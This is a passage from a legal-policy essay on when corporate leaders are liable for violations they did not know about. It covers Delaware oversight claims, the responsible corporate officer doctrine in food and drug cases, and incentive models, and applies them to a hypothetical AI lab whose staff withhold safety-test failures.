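In September 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the main laboratory of Teligent, which made generic drugs in New Jersey, and sent a letter listing five possible violations. The board met less than a week later. *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2025) describes what the company's administrator says happened before that meeting.

The chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, emailed the chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, to say that the slides did not mention the inspection and probably should. Richardson disagreed about the slides. He wrote that they needed to tell the directors, but that "formal slides tend to indicate we know exactly where we are going". Neither the slides nor the minutes mention the inspection. The minutes first show the directors discussing FDA problems in November 2017, after a second inspection.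 Grenfell-Gardner told them then that he expected no effect on future approvals.

The violations got worse. In 2019, before another inspection, Grenfell-Gardner wrote that he would almost prefer to "drywall" off one part of a plant. The plant's manager replied, "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig." Later that year the FDA found the main site's compliance unacceptable, so it could withhold approval of new products. Teligent filed for bankruptcy in 2021.

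Richardson's email could be innocent. He may have meant to brief the directors in person and worried that a slide would suggest more certainty than he had. But McCormick had to assume at this stage that the administrator's version was true, and she let the claims against both men proceed. According to Delaware Litigation (2025), she accepted that the board might never have received the warnings and said that officers who see red flags must deal with them or report them upwards. She dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer.

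Most of the directors' ignorance, if it was real, was their own fault. No committee was responsible for FDA compliance, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mention it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, McCormick considered this about as close as it gets to an "utter failure" to set up a reporting system, so the claims against the directors survived too. Section 141(e) offers little protection to directors who received no report.

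This case also got further because the administrator brought it. He controlled the company, so he could sue directly and read everything, including these emails. A shareholder would have had to get past the board first, and might have seen only minutes and board papers.

### What a company knows

Courts often have to decide what a company knew, for example when a victim asks for punitive damages. Under the *Restatement*, a company normally counts as knowing a fact if one of its agents knows it and the fact matters to that agent's work. The team lead's job is to report test results, so the lab would count as knowing about the 12 failures as soon as she did, whatever happened to her report afterwards.

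Courts make an exception for agents who act against the company, purely for their own benefit or someone else's. Delaware judges read this exception narrowly, and it rarely applies if the company also gained. If the vice president hid the figures so that the lab could launch on time, a court would probably still count her knowledge as the lab's. It might not if a competitor had bribed her to let a dangerous model be released.

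These rules determine what the law treats the company as knowing in its dealings with outsiders. If the lab sued the vice president, she could not use them to argue that it already knew what she had hidden from it. The rules also do not attribute employees' knowledge to the directors, because employees are agents of the company and not of its directors. A victim could therefore prove that the lab knew about the 30% failure rate even if no director did. The lab would have to pay, and its shareholders would bear the cost.

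Judges disagree about whether they can add together what several employees knew to decide what a company knew. In the honest-loss version, the team lead knows the failure rate, the engineers know nobody has tested their filter, and the vice president knows the launch is going ahead, but nobody knows all three facts. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. In 2010 another appeals court rejected this approach in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because it could make a company liable for fraud even if no employee had a guilty state of mind.

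The argument for combining what different employees knew is that a company could otherwise avoid liability by splitting up its work so that nobody sees the whole picture. But combining their knowledge can make poor communication count as deliberate wrongdoing. The approach seems fairer when a company is accused of breaking a rule that only requires it to file a report than when the violation depends on intent to deceive.

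### Honest loss and concealment in the lab

If the information was lost through honest mistakes, section 141(e) would probably protect the directors. The vice president's mistake about the filter was honest, so an oversight claim against her would fail. If she is an officer, the lab could still sue her for gross negligence, and it might win if she had no grounds for assuming someone had retested the model. The assistant only replaced a sentence with a colour. The team lead's phrase was vague, but she would have a good defence if her manager could open the spreadsheet.

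In the concealment version, the vice president left out the figures because she expected the directors to delay the launch if they saw them. The case against her is much stronger here, because her expectation suggests that the board would have wanted the information and that withholding it led to the release. But the lab would have to prove what she knew. Unless she had signed a certification, it would need her emails or the team lead's testimony.

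A vice president would have an agent's duty to pass on what she knew even if she were not legally an officer. Delaware companies decide for themselves which posts are officers, so she may legally be an ordinary employee. If she is an officer, she may also have a duty of oversight, but Mintz's *Delaware Court of Chancery Extends the Fiduciary Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes that the McDonald's ruling left unclear whether that duty covers all officers or only senior ones.

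The team lead is also an agent. She probably did what the law requires by giving the result to her manager, who told her not to circulate it. She would be more likely to be liable if she later saw the green mark, realised that the directors were being misled and kept quiet. Even then, the lab would gain little by suing her, because she has far less money than the lab has lost and is its best witness against the vice president.

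The directors may not want the lab to sue the vice president either, because her lawyers could then demand internal documents, which might show how few questions the directors had asked. Laster pointed out that a bankruptcy trustee does not have this worry. The directors of a lab still in business might prefer to dismiss her quietly.

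## How does food and drug law convict executives who did not know?

Under US food and drug law, if a company ships contaminated food or mislabelled drugs, any executive who had the authority to stop it and did not is guilty of a crime, even if they did not know about it. The Supreme Court established this rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, in 1943 and confirmed it in 1975. Prosecutors do not have to prove bad faith, the requirement on which most Delaware oversight claims fail. But they rarely use the doctrine, and in several of the best-known cases the executive had received some warning. Since May 2025, federal policy has also discouraged criminal cases against people who did not know they were breaking the rules.

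### Dotterweich and the mislabelled drugs

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 with shipping misbranded drugs twice and an adulterated drug once. A drug is misbranded if its label is false or inadequate, and adulterated if it is impure, below standard, or from unsanitary premises. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The court fined him $500 on each count and gave him 60 days of probation.

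An appeals court overturned the conviction. The Act exempts sellers who have a written guarantee from their supplier that the goods are lawful. The judges doubted that Congress expected employees to get such guarantees for themselves, and concluded that only the company could commit the offence.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if courts could punish only the company, dishonest firms would treat fines as a "license fee" for illegal business. Courts had already convicted individuals under a 1906 law, and Congress had passed the 1938 Act to make the rules stricter.

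Frankfurter admitted that the rule could be hard on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". But he reasoned that such a person can at least find out about the goods before they are shipped, while consumers are "wholly helpless". This argument depends on the executive being able to learn the facts, so it is less convincing when a subordinate has deliberately hidden them.

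Frankfurter refused to say which employees stand in a responsible relation to a danger, because he thought any definition would be "too treacherous". He left the decision to prosecutors, judges and juries. He also held that Dotterweich could be guilty even though the jury had not convicted the company. Prosecutors still have to prove that the company broke the law, but they do not need a verdict against the company.

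Frank Murphy dissented, pointing out that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the shipments or took part in them. Murphy thought guilt should be personal unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the Act referred only to "any person", without mentioning company officers.

### Rats at Acme Markets

John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings along the walls. They also found at least 20 mouse pellets beside bales of lime Jello, and one bale had a hole gnawed in it.

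The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He spoke to the vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would fix the problem. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating food. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with four counts based on the first inspection and one based on the second. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial.

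Park told the jury that he had given responsibility for sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than what they were already doing. This defence failed largely because of what he admitted under cross-examination. He agreed that he was responsible for sanitation throughout the company, that he had received the 1970 letter, that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The prosecutor told the jury that the system had failed three times and that Park was the person who could have changed it. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

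An appeals court ordered a new trial, ruling that the jury should have had to find some "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in United States v. Park (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that executives must look for violations and correct them, but that their main duty is to set up measures to prevent them. He accepted that this was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect health.

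Burger was not persuaded that Acme was too big for Park to control. He reasoned that even if nobody could supervise daily conditions in 874 shops, the chief executive might still be able to deal with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. Burger also noted that the Senate had voted in 1948 to limit the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but Congress dropped the change before passing the bill.

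The ruling did not settle whether an executive must have been careless. Burger wrote that a responsible share in a violation implies "some measure of blameworthiness", but he did not require prosecutors to prove a separate wrongful act. In his dissent, Potter Stewart agreed with the majority's standard, which he thought was negligence. He objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jurors, and had in effect told them to convict Park if they thought he was guilty.

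Park's case is weaker support for convicting an executive who knew nothing than its reputation suggests. He knew about the problems at the Philadelphia warehouse before the first four violations, and about those at the Baltimore warehouse before the fifth. Prosecutors could use the 1970 letter against him because it showed he had reason to doubt his subordinates. He might still have won under Delaware law. Although the letters specifically warned of lawbreaking, he had asked about the second one and accepted a plausible answer, which a court would probably have treated as a good-faith response.

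### What prosecutors must prove

Under Park, prosecutors have to prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

- The company violated the Act.
- The executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
- He failed to do so.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive knew about the violation, took part in it or meant any harm. A job title alone is not enough, so in Park's case they read out the bylaw that put the chief executive in charge of the company's affairs and employees. More than one person can have the necessary authority, and the head of Acme's Baltimore division might well have had it too.

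An executive can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, since the Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible". If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Park's reliance on subordinates could have supported this argument, because his lawyers had not asked the judge to explain the defence to the jury.

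Later courts have read the defence narrowly. In 1976 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the conviction of the president of Y. Hata, a food company in Hawaii, after birds got into its warehouse and ate the rice. He had planned to put the food in a wire cage, but the court saw no reason he couldn't have built it sooner. That same year the court ruled against Starr, an officer of another food company, who blamed a janitor for ignoring his orders to deal with mice. It held that executives have to anticipate their subordinates' failings, so an executive can't show he was powerless just by proving that somebody else let him down.

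### Prison for the owners of Quality Egg

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that sickened an estimated 56,000 Americans. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

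Both DeCosters said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them. The government accepted that its investigation had found no one at the company who knew. But some tests of the hens and barns had been positive for salmonella since 2006, and the number of positive results grew over time. Before July 2010 the company had tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and that test was negative. The DeCosters had previously got rid of salmonella at their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice. They hired the same consultants in Iowa but carried out the measures less effectively there.

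The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, a less serious class of crime, as responsible corporate officers. The trial judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison. They appealed against the prison sentences, which the court upheld by two votes to one in the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). The three judges disagreed about whether an executive has to be negligent:

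| Judge | View of negligence | View of the prison sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Diana Murphy | The DeCosters were negligent. She did not say that prosecutors must always prove negligence. | Lawful, because the sentences were short and the law does not require knowledge |
| Raymond Gruender | Park requires negligence, and the DeCosters were negligent. | Lawful, because they were being punished for their own carelessness |
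| Arlen Beam (dissenting) | It was unfair to call them negligent when nobody knew about the contamination. | Unconstitutional, because they had no guilty state of mind |

Gruender and Beam both had serious doubts about imprisoning an executive solely for what his subordinates did, but they disagreed about whether that described the DeCosters' case. Beam also pointed out that no rule had required Quality Egg to test its eggs until July 2010, and that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. But in 1943 another appeals court had upheld a three-month sentence for a company president who shipped bad eggs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the DeCosters' case in 2017.

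The case also involved concealment. Quality Egg's employees had lied to auditors, falsified food safety records and bribed a government inspector. The DeCosters argued that they had not approved any of this and that it was unrelated to the outbreak. The trial judge found that they knew about the deception and bribery of inspectors. He also inferred that they had created a workplace where employees felt comfortable breaking the rules, and perhaps under pressure to do so. The employees' dishonesty therefore counted in favour of a prison sentence for the DeCosters.

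### Purdue and Blue Bell

In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma that sold the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty to a felony. Some of its staff had told doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids. Its chief executive, chief lawyer and former chief medical officer pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours, as responsible corporate officers, and did not admit knowing about the false claims. None of them went to prison, but together they paid about $34.5 million.

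The heaviest penalty came later, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, banned the three men from taking part in federal health programmes such as Medicare. It eventually set the ban at 12 years. These programmes will not pay for goods or services that a banned person helps to provide, so few drug companies can employ one. In 2012 a divided appeals court ruled that HHS could ban the men because their offence was related to fraud, even though they had not admitted to fraud. But the court told HHS to reconsider the length of the ban because the department had not properly explained it.

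A commentary published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, argued that this could amount to a lifetime ban from the industry. It said the Supreme Court had accepted convictions without proof of knowledge on the understanding that the penalties would be fairly mild. The Purdue bans are also a problem for Murphy's reasoning about the DeCosters. She thought their convictions did little damage, partly because the record showed no penalties beyond the sentence, but a drug company executive convicted of the same misdemeanour could lose his career.

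Prosecutors first charged Paul Kruse, the chief executive of Blue Bell during the listeria outbreak, with conspiracy and fraud, alleging that he had tried to hide the contamination from customers. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in 2022. The next year Kruse pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the contaminated ice cream and paid a $100,000 fine. The misdemeanour charge did not require prosecutors to prove that he had intended to deceive anybody.

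The misdemeanour can therefore be a compromise when prosecutors suspect that an executive knew more than they can prove. It spares the executive the risk of a felony conviction and the prosecutors the risk of losing at trial. The conviction alone does not show whether the executive knew.

### Which cases prosecutors choose

A first offence without intent to deceive carries up to a year in prison. The Act sets the maximum fine at $1,000, but a general federal law raises it to $100,000 for an individual if nobody has died. The offence is a felony carrying up to three years in prison if the executive intended to defraud or mislead. It is also a felony, with the same maximum sentence, if he already has a conviction under the Act, even if he knew nothing about the new violation.

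The FDA does not prosecute these crimes itself but refers them to the Department of Justice. Under the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), its staff should first consider the executive's position and whether he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. They should then ask whether the violation:

- harmed the public or could have done so;
- was obvious, serious or widespread; and
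- was part of a pattern or followed earlier warnings.

Staff also consider the strength of the evidence and whether a prosecution would be a sensible use of resources. These factors are only guidance, so an executive cannot have a case dismissed because it does not meet them. The manual describes the doctrine as allowing a conviction without proof of "intent or even negligence", a broader reading than Gruender's. In practice, the factors steer staff towards executives who had some reason to know, since a chief executive should have heard about an obvious and widespread problem that continues after a warning.

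The trade publication Healthcare Packaging describes these prosecutions as rare. The FDA values them partly because they deter other executives. An editorial in the medical journal JAMA called for more of them, according to the FDA Law Blog, which is written by lawyers and disagreed with the editorial.

### The 2025 order against strict liability

On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an executive order that describes strict criminal liability as "generally disfavored". It tells agencies to consider civil rather than criminal penalties for strict liability offences, and says criminal cases should focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. This is almost the opposite of the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which executives can be convicted of violations they did not know about.

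However, the order defines a "criminal regulatory offense" as a federal regulation with a criminal penalty. An Act of Congress created the offences in Dotterweich, Park and DeCoster, so the order, read literally, does not cover them. The distinction is less clear in practice, because whether a product breaks the Act can depend on detailed FDA regulations. The order also gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court.

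HHS issued a policy on criminal referrals in June 2025, according to Reed Smith's *HHS Announces Policy on Criminal Referrals for Regulatory Violations* (2025). HHS was one of several agencies to adopt the order's four factors, according to Husch Blackwell's *Trump Administration Clarifies Criminal Enforcement Priorities*. The factors are the harm done or risked, the defendant's possible gain, any specialist knowledge or licence he held, and evidence that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in April that its prosecutors would consider the same factors, but allowed for exceptions. The fourth factor would help an executive who had not heard of a violation, but the third would often count against him, since people who run drug companies usually have specialist knowledge.

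In May, HHS (2026) listed the criminal offences in its regulations. Of the FDA's 14 entries, seven were strict liability and the other seven required intent to deceive or a previous conviction. The department promised to consider alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate" and to prioritise deliberate wrongdoing. This changes how the government uses the law, but the law remains in force. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so an executive who ignores the doctrine now could face charges under a later administration.

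According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), the order could greatly reduce the number of criminal cases under the Act if the government carries it out as written. The Department of Justice has also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which supervised these cases, and moved its staff to other units. Some cases may now go to local prosecutors with less experience of food and drug law.

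Recent cases against executives have mostly alleged deliberate deception. In March 2025, three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty to felonies after the company hid a fault that made its blood lead tests read too low. Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, treats these as responsible corporate officer cases. But the chief executive and chief operating officer admitted intent to defraud and mislead, and the third executive admitted making false statements to the FDA, so prosecutors did not need the doctrine's main advantage, which is that it can convict executives who did not know. The chief executive received a year of home detention and the chief operating officer nine months. Neither went to prison, although the DeCosters had gone to prison for a lesser crime.

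The Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA* announced that the executive would plead guilty to withholding reports with intent to defraud. The company, which made a blood filter used on cancer patients, agreed to meet certain conditions in exchange for a three-year delay in its prosecution.

Companies can still face charges over contaminated food. In May 2026 Abuelito Cheese pleaded guilty after a listeria outbreak that killed one person and hospitalized at least 13. FDA inspectors had found listeria in the company's factory in early 2020, according to Regulatory Oversight's *From Warning Letter to Guilty Plea* (2026).

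The government can also use civil law against an executive personally. In March 2025 a court issued an agreed order against the ice cream maker Totally Cool and its chief executive, after listeria was found in the company's factory. Someone who disobeys such an order can be fined or jailed for contempt of court, though the order itself is not a conviction.

### The four cases under this rule

Suppose it were a crime for a company to release a model that had exceeded its limit in a safety test, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine applied. The invented lab would have committed the underlying offence in all four cases.

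Prosecutors would probably charge the chief executive, who could have stopped the release. They could also charge the vice president for safety if she had the authority to delay it. Outside directors are the main targets of Delaware oversight suits, but they would be less exposed to prosecution because one director usually cannot stop a release without the board.

In the no-channel case, the chief executive would have very little defence. His main duty would be to set up preventive measures, and he never arranged for anyone to tell him about dangerous test results. An honest belief that someone else was handling the problem could defeat a Delaware oversight claim, but it would not help him here, because he had the authority to check and to set up a reporting system.

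The case where the information was lost honestly depends more on whether a conviction requires negligence. On the FDA's reading, the chief executive is guilty because he could have asked for the spreadsheet or ordered another test of the filter. On Gruender's reading, prosecutors would have to show that a careful chief executive would have done so. Their case would be stronger if he had seen the phrase "acceptable after mitigations", and much stronger if an earlier model's results had been lost in the same way and he had kept the same people and procedures, as Park did after the Philadelphia letter.

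Concealment gives the chief executive a better defence, but it does not by itself make him powerless. He could have required the test team to send him its figures directly, or hired someone outside the company to check them. The Starr ruling suggests he should have anticipated that a subordinate might fail him. If he had taken both precautions and the vice president had forged the figures from both sources, a jury might accept that he could not have prevented the release. Even if it did not, on Gruender's reading he would not be guilty, because he had not been careless.

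Prosecutors might also prefer to charge only the person who lied. Peter Stoll, a regulatory specialist at the medical device company Aesculap, forged letters saying the FDA had cleared its products. In January 2024 a court sentenced him to a year in prison and ordered him to pay the company more than $122,000. Aesculap later reached an agreement that let it avoid prosecution.

In the avoidance case, the chief executive could have found out about the failures but used his authority to avoid learning of them. Prosecutors could convict him of the misdemeanour without proving why he told the vice president to keep raw test numbers out of writing. For a felony, they would have to show that he meant to defraud or mislead someone, such as a regulator. His instruction would be useful evidence of that intent, but he could reply that he only wanted shorter board papers.

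## Do leaders learn more when ignorance is no defence?

In theory, leaders have a reason to look for problems if they can be punished for ones they did not know about, and a reason not to look if they can be punished only for ones they knew about. In practice the difference is less clear, because heavier penalties also give subordinates and companies reasons to hide evidence. Studies of accounting rules have found signs of both effects. Some rules fall between the two approaches, punishing leaders who failed to look and sparing those who looked carefully. One of these, a British rule for senior bankers, covers leaders who did not know about a problem because they trusted others, a kind of ignorance that Delaware law usually excuses.

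### A model of the decision to look

Suppose the chief executive of the invented lab is deciding whether to order an extra safety check before a launch.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has a serious problem | r | 10% |
| Chance that the check finds the problem | q | 80% |
| Cost of the check | c | $1 million |
| Cost of fixing a problem once found | k | $5 million |
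| Chance that an unfixed problem causes harm | h | 50% |
| Penalty after harm | F | $50 million |

For simplicity, he bears all these costs, and F is the value he puts on everything he stands to lose, including his job and his freedom.

If the law punishes only leaders who knew about the problem, a leader who skips the check pays nothing. If he orders it, he pays $1 million for the check, plus an average of $0.4 million because there is an 8% chance that he finds a problem and has to fix it. (He would fix it, because ignoring a known problem would cost him an expected $25 million.) The check therefore costs him $1.4 million on average and brings him no benefit.

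Under strict liability, skipping the check costs him r × h × F, or $2.5 million on average. Ordering it costs $1.9 million, which is the same $1.4 million plus $0.5 million for the chance that the check misses a real problem. In general, the check is worth ordering if r × q × (hF − k) is greater than c. Here the left side is $1.6 million, which is greater than c, so the check is worth ordering.

A third rule would penalise him only for not checking. To make him check, the penalty would have to cost him more than $1.4 million on average. If courts could impose it only after harm, which follows 5% of launches without a check, it would have to be more than $28 million. Under strict liability, the penalty would have to be more than $35 million, because the check misses a fifth of problems and he would still be liable for those.

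Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) reached a similar result in a more general analysis. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, people who must pay for any harm they cause will find out as much about the risk as is good for society. A negligence rule may or may not have this effect, depending on whether courts judge only the care someone took or also the decision not to find out more.

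Delaware's duty of oversight is close to the rule that punishes only those who knew. In *How Directors' Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark Are Evolving* (Arlen, 2023), the law professor Jennifer Arlen points out that breaking the law is often profitable. Directors of a company that profits this way have good reason not to ask about violations, because once they know, they must stop them or face liability. She wants courts to require directors to set up systems for detecting suspected violations, get regular reports on the findings, and oversee the investigations. These duties would cover only important legal risks, such as those that could kill or seriously injure people.

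Arlen thought Delaware was already moving this way, citing the rulings on Blue Bell and the first Boeing case. The second Boeing ruling suggests the shift has limits, because it gave directors little reason to check the reports they receive.

### When looking makes punishment more likely

The model assumes that ordering the check does not affect the chance of punishment if harm follows. But a check leaves records that prosecutors can use. Arlen has argued since the 1990s that strict liability can therefore discourage companies from policing themselves.

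*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates this with a company that is strictly liable for its employees' wrongdoing. If the company does not monitor them, five employees break the law and each has a one-in-five chance of being caught, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but each has a one-in-two chance of being caught, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

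How much this matters depends on whether the authorities would have found out anyway. In the model, the check cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 1%. The records would cancel out that benefit at every level of penalty only if they made punishment more than five times as likely. This could happen with a fraud that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice. It is much less likely after a plane crash or a food poisoning outbreak, which officials will investigate whatever the company's files contain.

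Harm from an AI model could be either kind. Everyone could see that someone had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own investigation linked the attack to its agents. A lab that kept fewer logs might have been harder to blame.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish between measures that make wrongdoing harder, such as locking up dangerous drugs, and measures that make it easier to detect. Strict liability works well for the first kind, because companies know better than courts which precautions are worth paying for. A duty to monitor works better for the second, because a company that does its duty isn't held liable for what it finds. Safety tests belong to both kinds, since they let a lab fix its model and produce evidence against the lab. Arlen and Kraakman favour a mixture, with high penalties that fall sharply, but not to zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report.

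Their analysis is about companies. An executive, unlike a company, may be able to pass the blame to a subordinate or leave before anyone discovers the harm. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 2012) argues that deterring corporate crime generally requires punishing both companies and individuals.

### How people around the leader respond

In a real lab, other people would run the check, and their reports would depend partly on what they expect to happen next. A vice president who thinks a bad result could send her boss to prison may be less willing to write it down. If the model's other numbers stay the same, the check stops being worthwhile once its chance of finding a problem falls below 50%. Strict liability could therefore undermine itself if the fear it creates makes staff much less candid.

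Insurance also weakens the incentive to check. The chief executive will order the check only if he stands to lose at least $35 million of the $50 million penalty himself, so he will skip it if an insurer or the company would pay more than 30%, unless the insurer charges less to leaders who check. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had paid anything out of their own pockets. Insurers also paid the whole settlement in the first Boeing case.

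Criminal penalties are harder to pass on. *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"* (Petrin, 2012) explains that a typical directors' and officers' insurance policy pays for an executive's legal defence in a prosecution under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, but not for the fine.

Petrin worries about the opposite problem, too much caution. Executives who are personally at risk may buy expensive compliance programmes and micromanage their staff. The model leaves this out because it assumes that one person pays for both the check and the penalty. In a real company, shareholders pay for the check and the executive suffers the penalty. The executive would therefore welcome a check that costs $1 million and has only a 5% chance of finding the problem, even though it would reduce his expected penalty by just $125,000. He might also like a check that finds nothing but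 would look good in court.

Such programmes can harm subordinates in another way. In *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999), the criminologist William Laufer argues that when prosecutors reward companies for regulating themselves, they tend to convict lower-ranking employees and let large companies off with civil penalties.

The philosopher and law professor John Hasnas expects strict liability to change who becomes an executive. In *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, he borrows a distinction between "ideal entrepreneurs", who take business risks but refuse to break the law, and "swashbucklers", who treat legal penalties as another business cost. If executives can be prosecuted even when they take care, he predicts that ideal entrepreneurs will look for safer jobs, while swashbucklers will stay and put their effort into hiding violations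 from the authorities.

Hasnas states this as fact but offers no data. He also asks why executives would take precautions if they could be punished anyway. One answer, based on the model, is that precautions make the violation itself less likely. The check saves the chief executive $0.6 million on average, even though it does not guarantee that he will escape punishment. The argument about careful people leaving is more plausible, especially if the penalty is prison and the executive has little control over the outcome.

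In his comparison with accident law, Hasnas accepts that strict liability suits activities that remain very dangerous however careful people are, because society wants less of them. He thinks that running a company is not such an activity. But if some AI models are so dangerous that no amount of testing makes them safe to release, a rule that deters executives from releasing them may be desirable.

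### What happened when executives had more to lose

As of 2012, Petrin had found no empirical evidence that the responsible corporate officer doctrine deters violations better than penalties on companies alone. The nearest evidence comes from accounting, where executives face losses under several rules if their company has to correct its published accounts.

One of these rules resembles strict liability. Since 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have needed a policy for taking back executives' bonuses if a correction to the accounts shows that they earned too much, even if they had nothing to do with the mistake. Affected companies strengthened their accounting, and their share prices rose by about 1% to 2% around the key announcements, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025). Investors evidently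 expected some benefit, but few companies have reported taking back any pay, so it is too early to say much about how executives behave when they actually face a loss.

The accounting researcher Jonathan Pyzoha tested that situation in an experiment. For *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization on Financial Reporting*, he asked 60 finance chiefs, controllers and treasurers to imagine that an outside auditor had proposed a correction that would cost them part of their pay. He varied how their pay worked and how well the auditor knew their industry. In a later version with 112 participants, he found that executives resisted corrections to protect their pay, and resisted more when the auditor was weaker. Fewer corrections could therefore mean that companies make fewer mistakes or that they admit to fewer.

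Another experiment, by Jennifer Nichol, had a similar result. CPA Practice Advisor reported that penalties can make people work harder but also encourage them to exaggerate or falsify what they achieved.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers to report serious weaknesses in their company's financial controls. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examines companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses, so the weaknesses must have existed at the time. Only a minority of the companies had reported them before the correction, and that proportion fell over the years.

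With Biyu Wu, the same researchers also found that companies that had reported their weaknesses were generally more likely to face penalties after a correction than companies that had not. They suggested that a manager who has disclosed a weakness cannot later claim to have been unaware of it, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). Arlen described a very similar problem. However, the study was not an experiment, and the companies that disclosed weaknesses may have had worse ones.

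Denmark took a different approach in 2001, when it passed a law protecting aviation staff from punishment if they promptly reported their own mistakes, except in serious cases such as gross negligence. The law also made failing to report an offence. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase suggests that staff had been keeping a great deal to themselves, although many of the new reports were probably about minor matters, and the increase does not prove that flying became safer.

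The Danish law protected people who supplied information, whereas the accounting rules expose the people who receive it to liability. A lab could be subject to both kinds of rule, so that a team lead who reports a failed test is immune and a chief executive who never asks about it is liable.

### Is it fair to punish someone who did not know?

Even if strict liability made leaders better informed, it might be wrong to convict people who had done nothing wrong themselves. Hasnas thinks it is, and calls the refusal to punish without proof of personal wrongdoing "the glory of the system". Petrin likewise cites Justice Murphy's dissent in Dotterweich, and adds that the company should bear the risks of its business because it receives the profits. He wants courts to apply the responsible corporate officer doctrine only where a statute clearly calls for it, and only in rare cases of knowing or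 intentional misconduct.

The usual reply, which builds on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Dotterweich* and *Park*, is that executives choose the job and control the staff, budgets and reporting lines that determine whether a violation happens. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) similarly describes managers as prime targets for incentives to prevent corporate crime, even when they commit none themselves, because they have leverage over employees.

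The ethicist Amy Sepinwall, whose work Hasnas criticises, goes further. She compares a company to a relay team, whose members all lose their medals if one of them took drugs, whether or not the others knew. She argues that executives accept praise and bonuses for successes they had little to do with, so they should also accept blame for the company's crimes. She would blame them even for crimes they could not have prevented, although she recommends only mild penalties.

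Hasnas doubts that penalties would stay mild. He mentions an executive who received three years in prison and a $1.3 million fine as a responsible corporate officer under the Clean Water Act, for violations that required only negligence.

The argument from control is better than the argument from team spirit, but it justifies punishing leaders only for what they controlled. It supports punishing a chief executive who never set up a way to hear about test results, but not one whose vice president forged both the lab's figures and the outside checker's. The relay team comparison does not justify punishing the second executive either, because officials take away the innocent runners' medals but do not fine or imprison them.

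The two sides disagree less about money. Hasnas allows that if executives share in their company's gains, it may be fair to take back gains that came from wrongdoing, but he rejects blaming them for the wrongdoing. A lab could therefore cancel bonuses after a harmful release without asking who was at fault, and the law could reserve convictions for people who were at least careless.

### Wilful blindness

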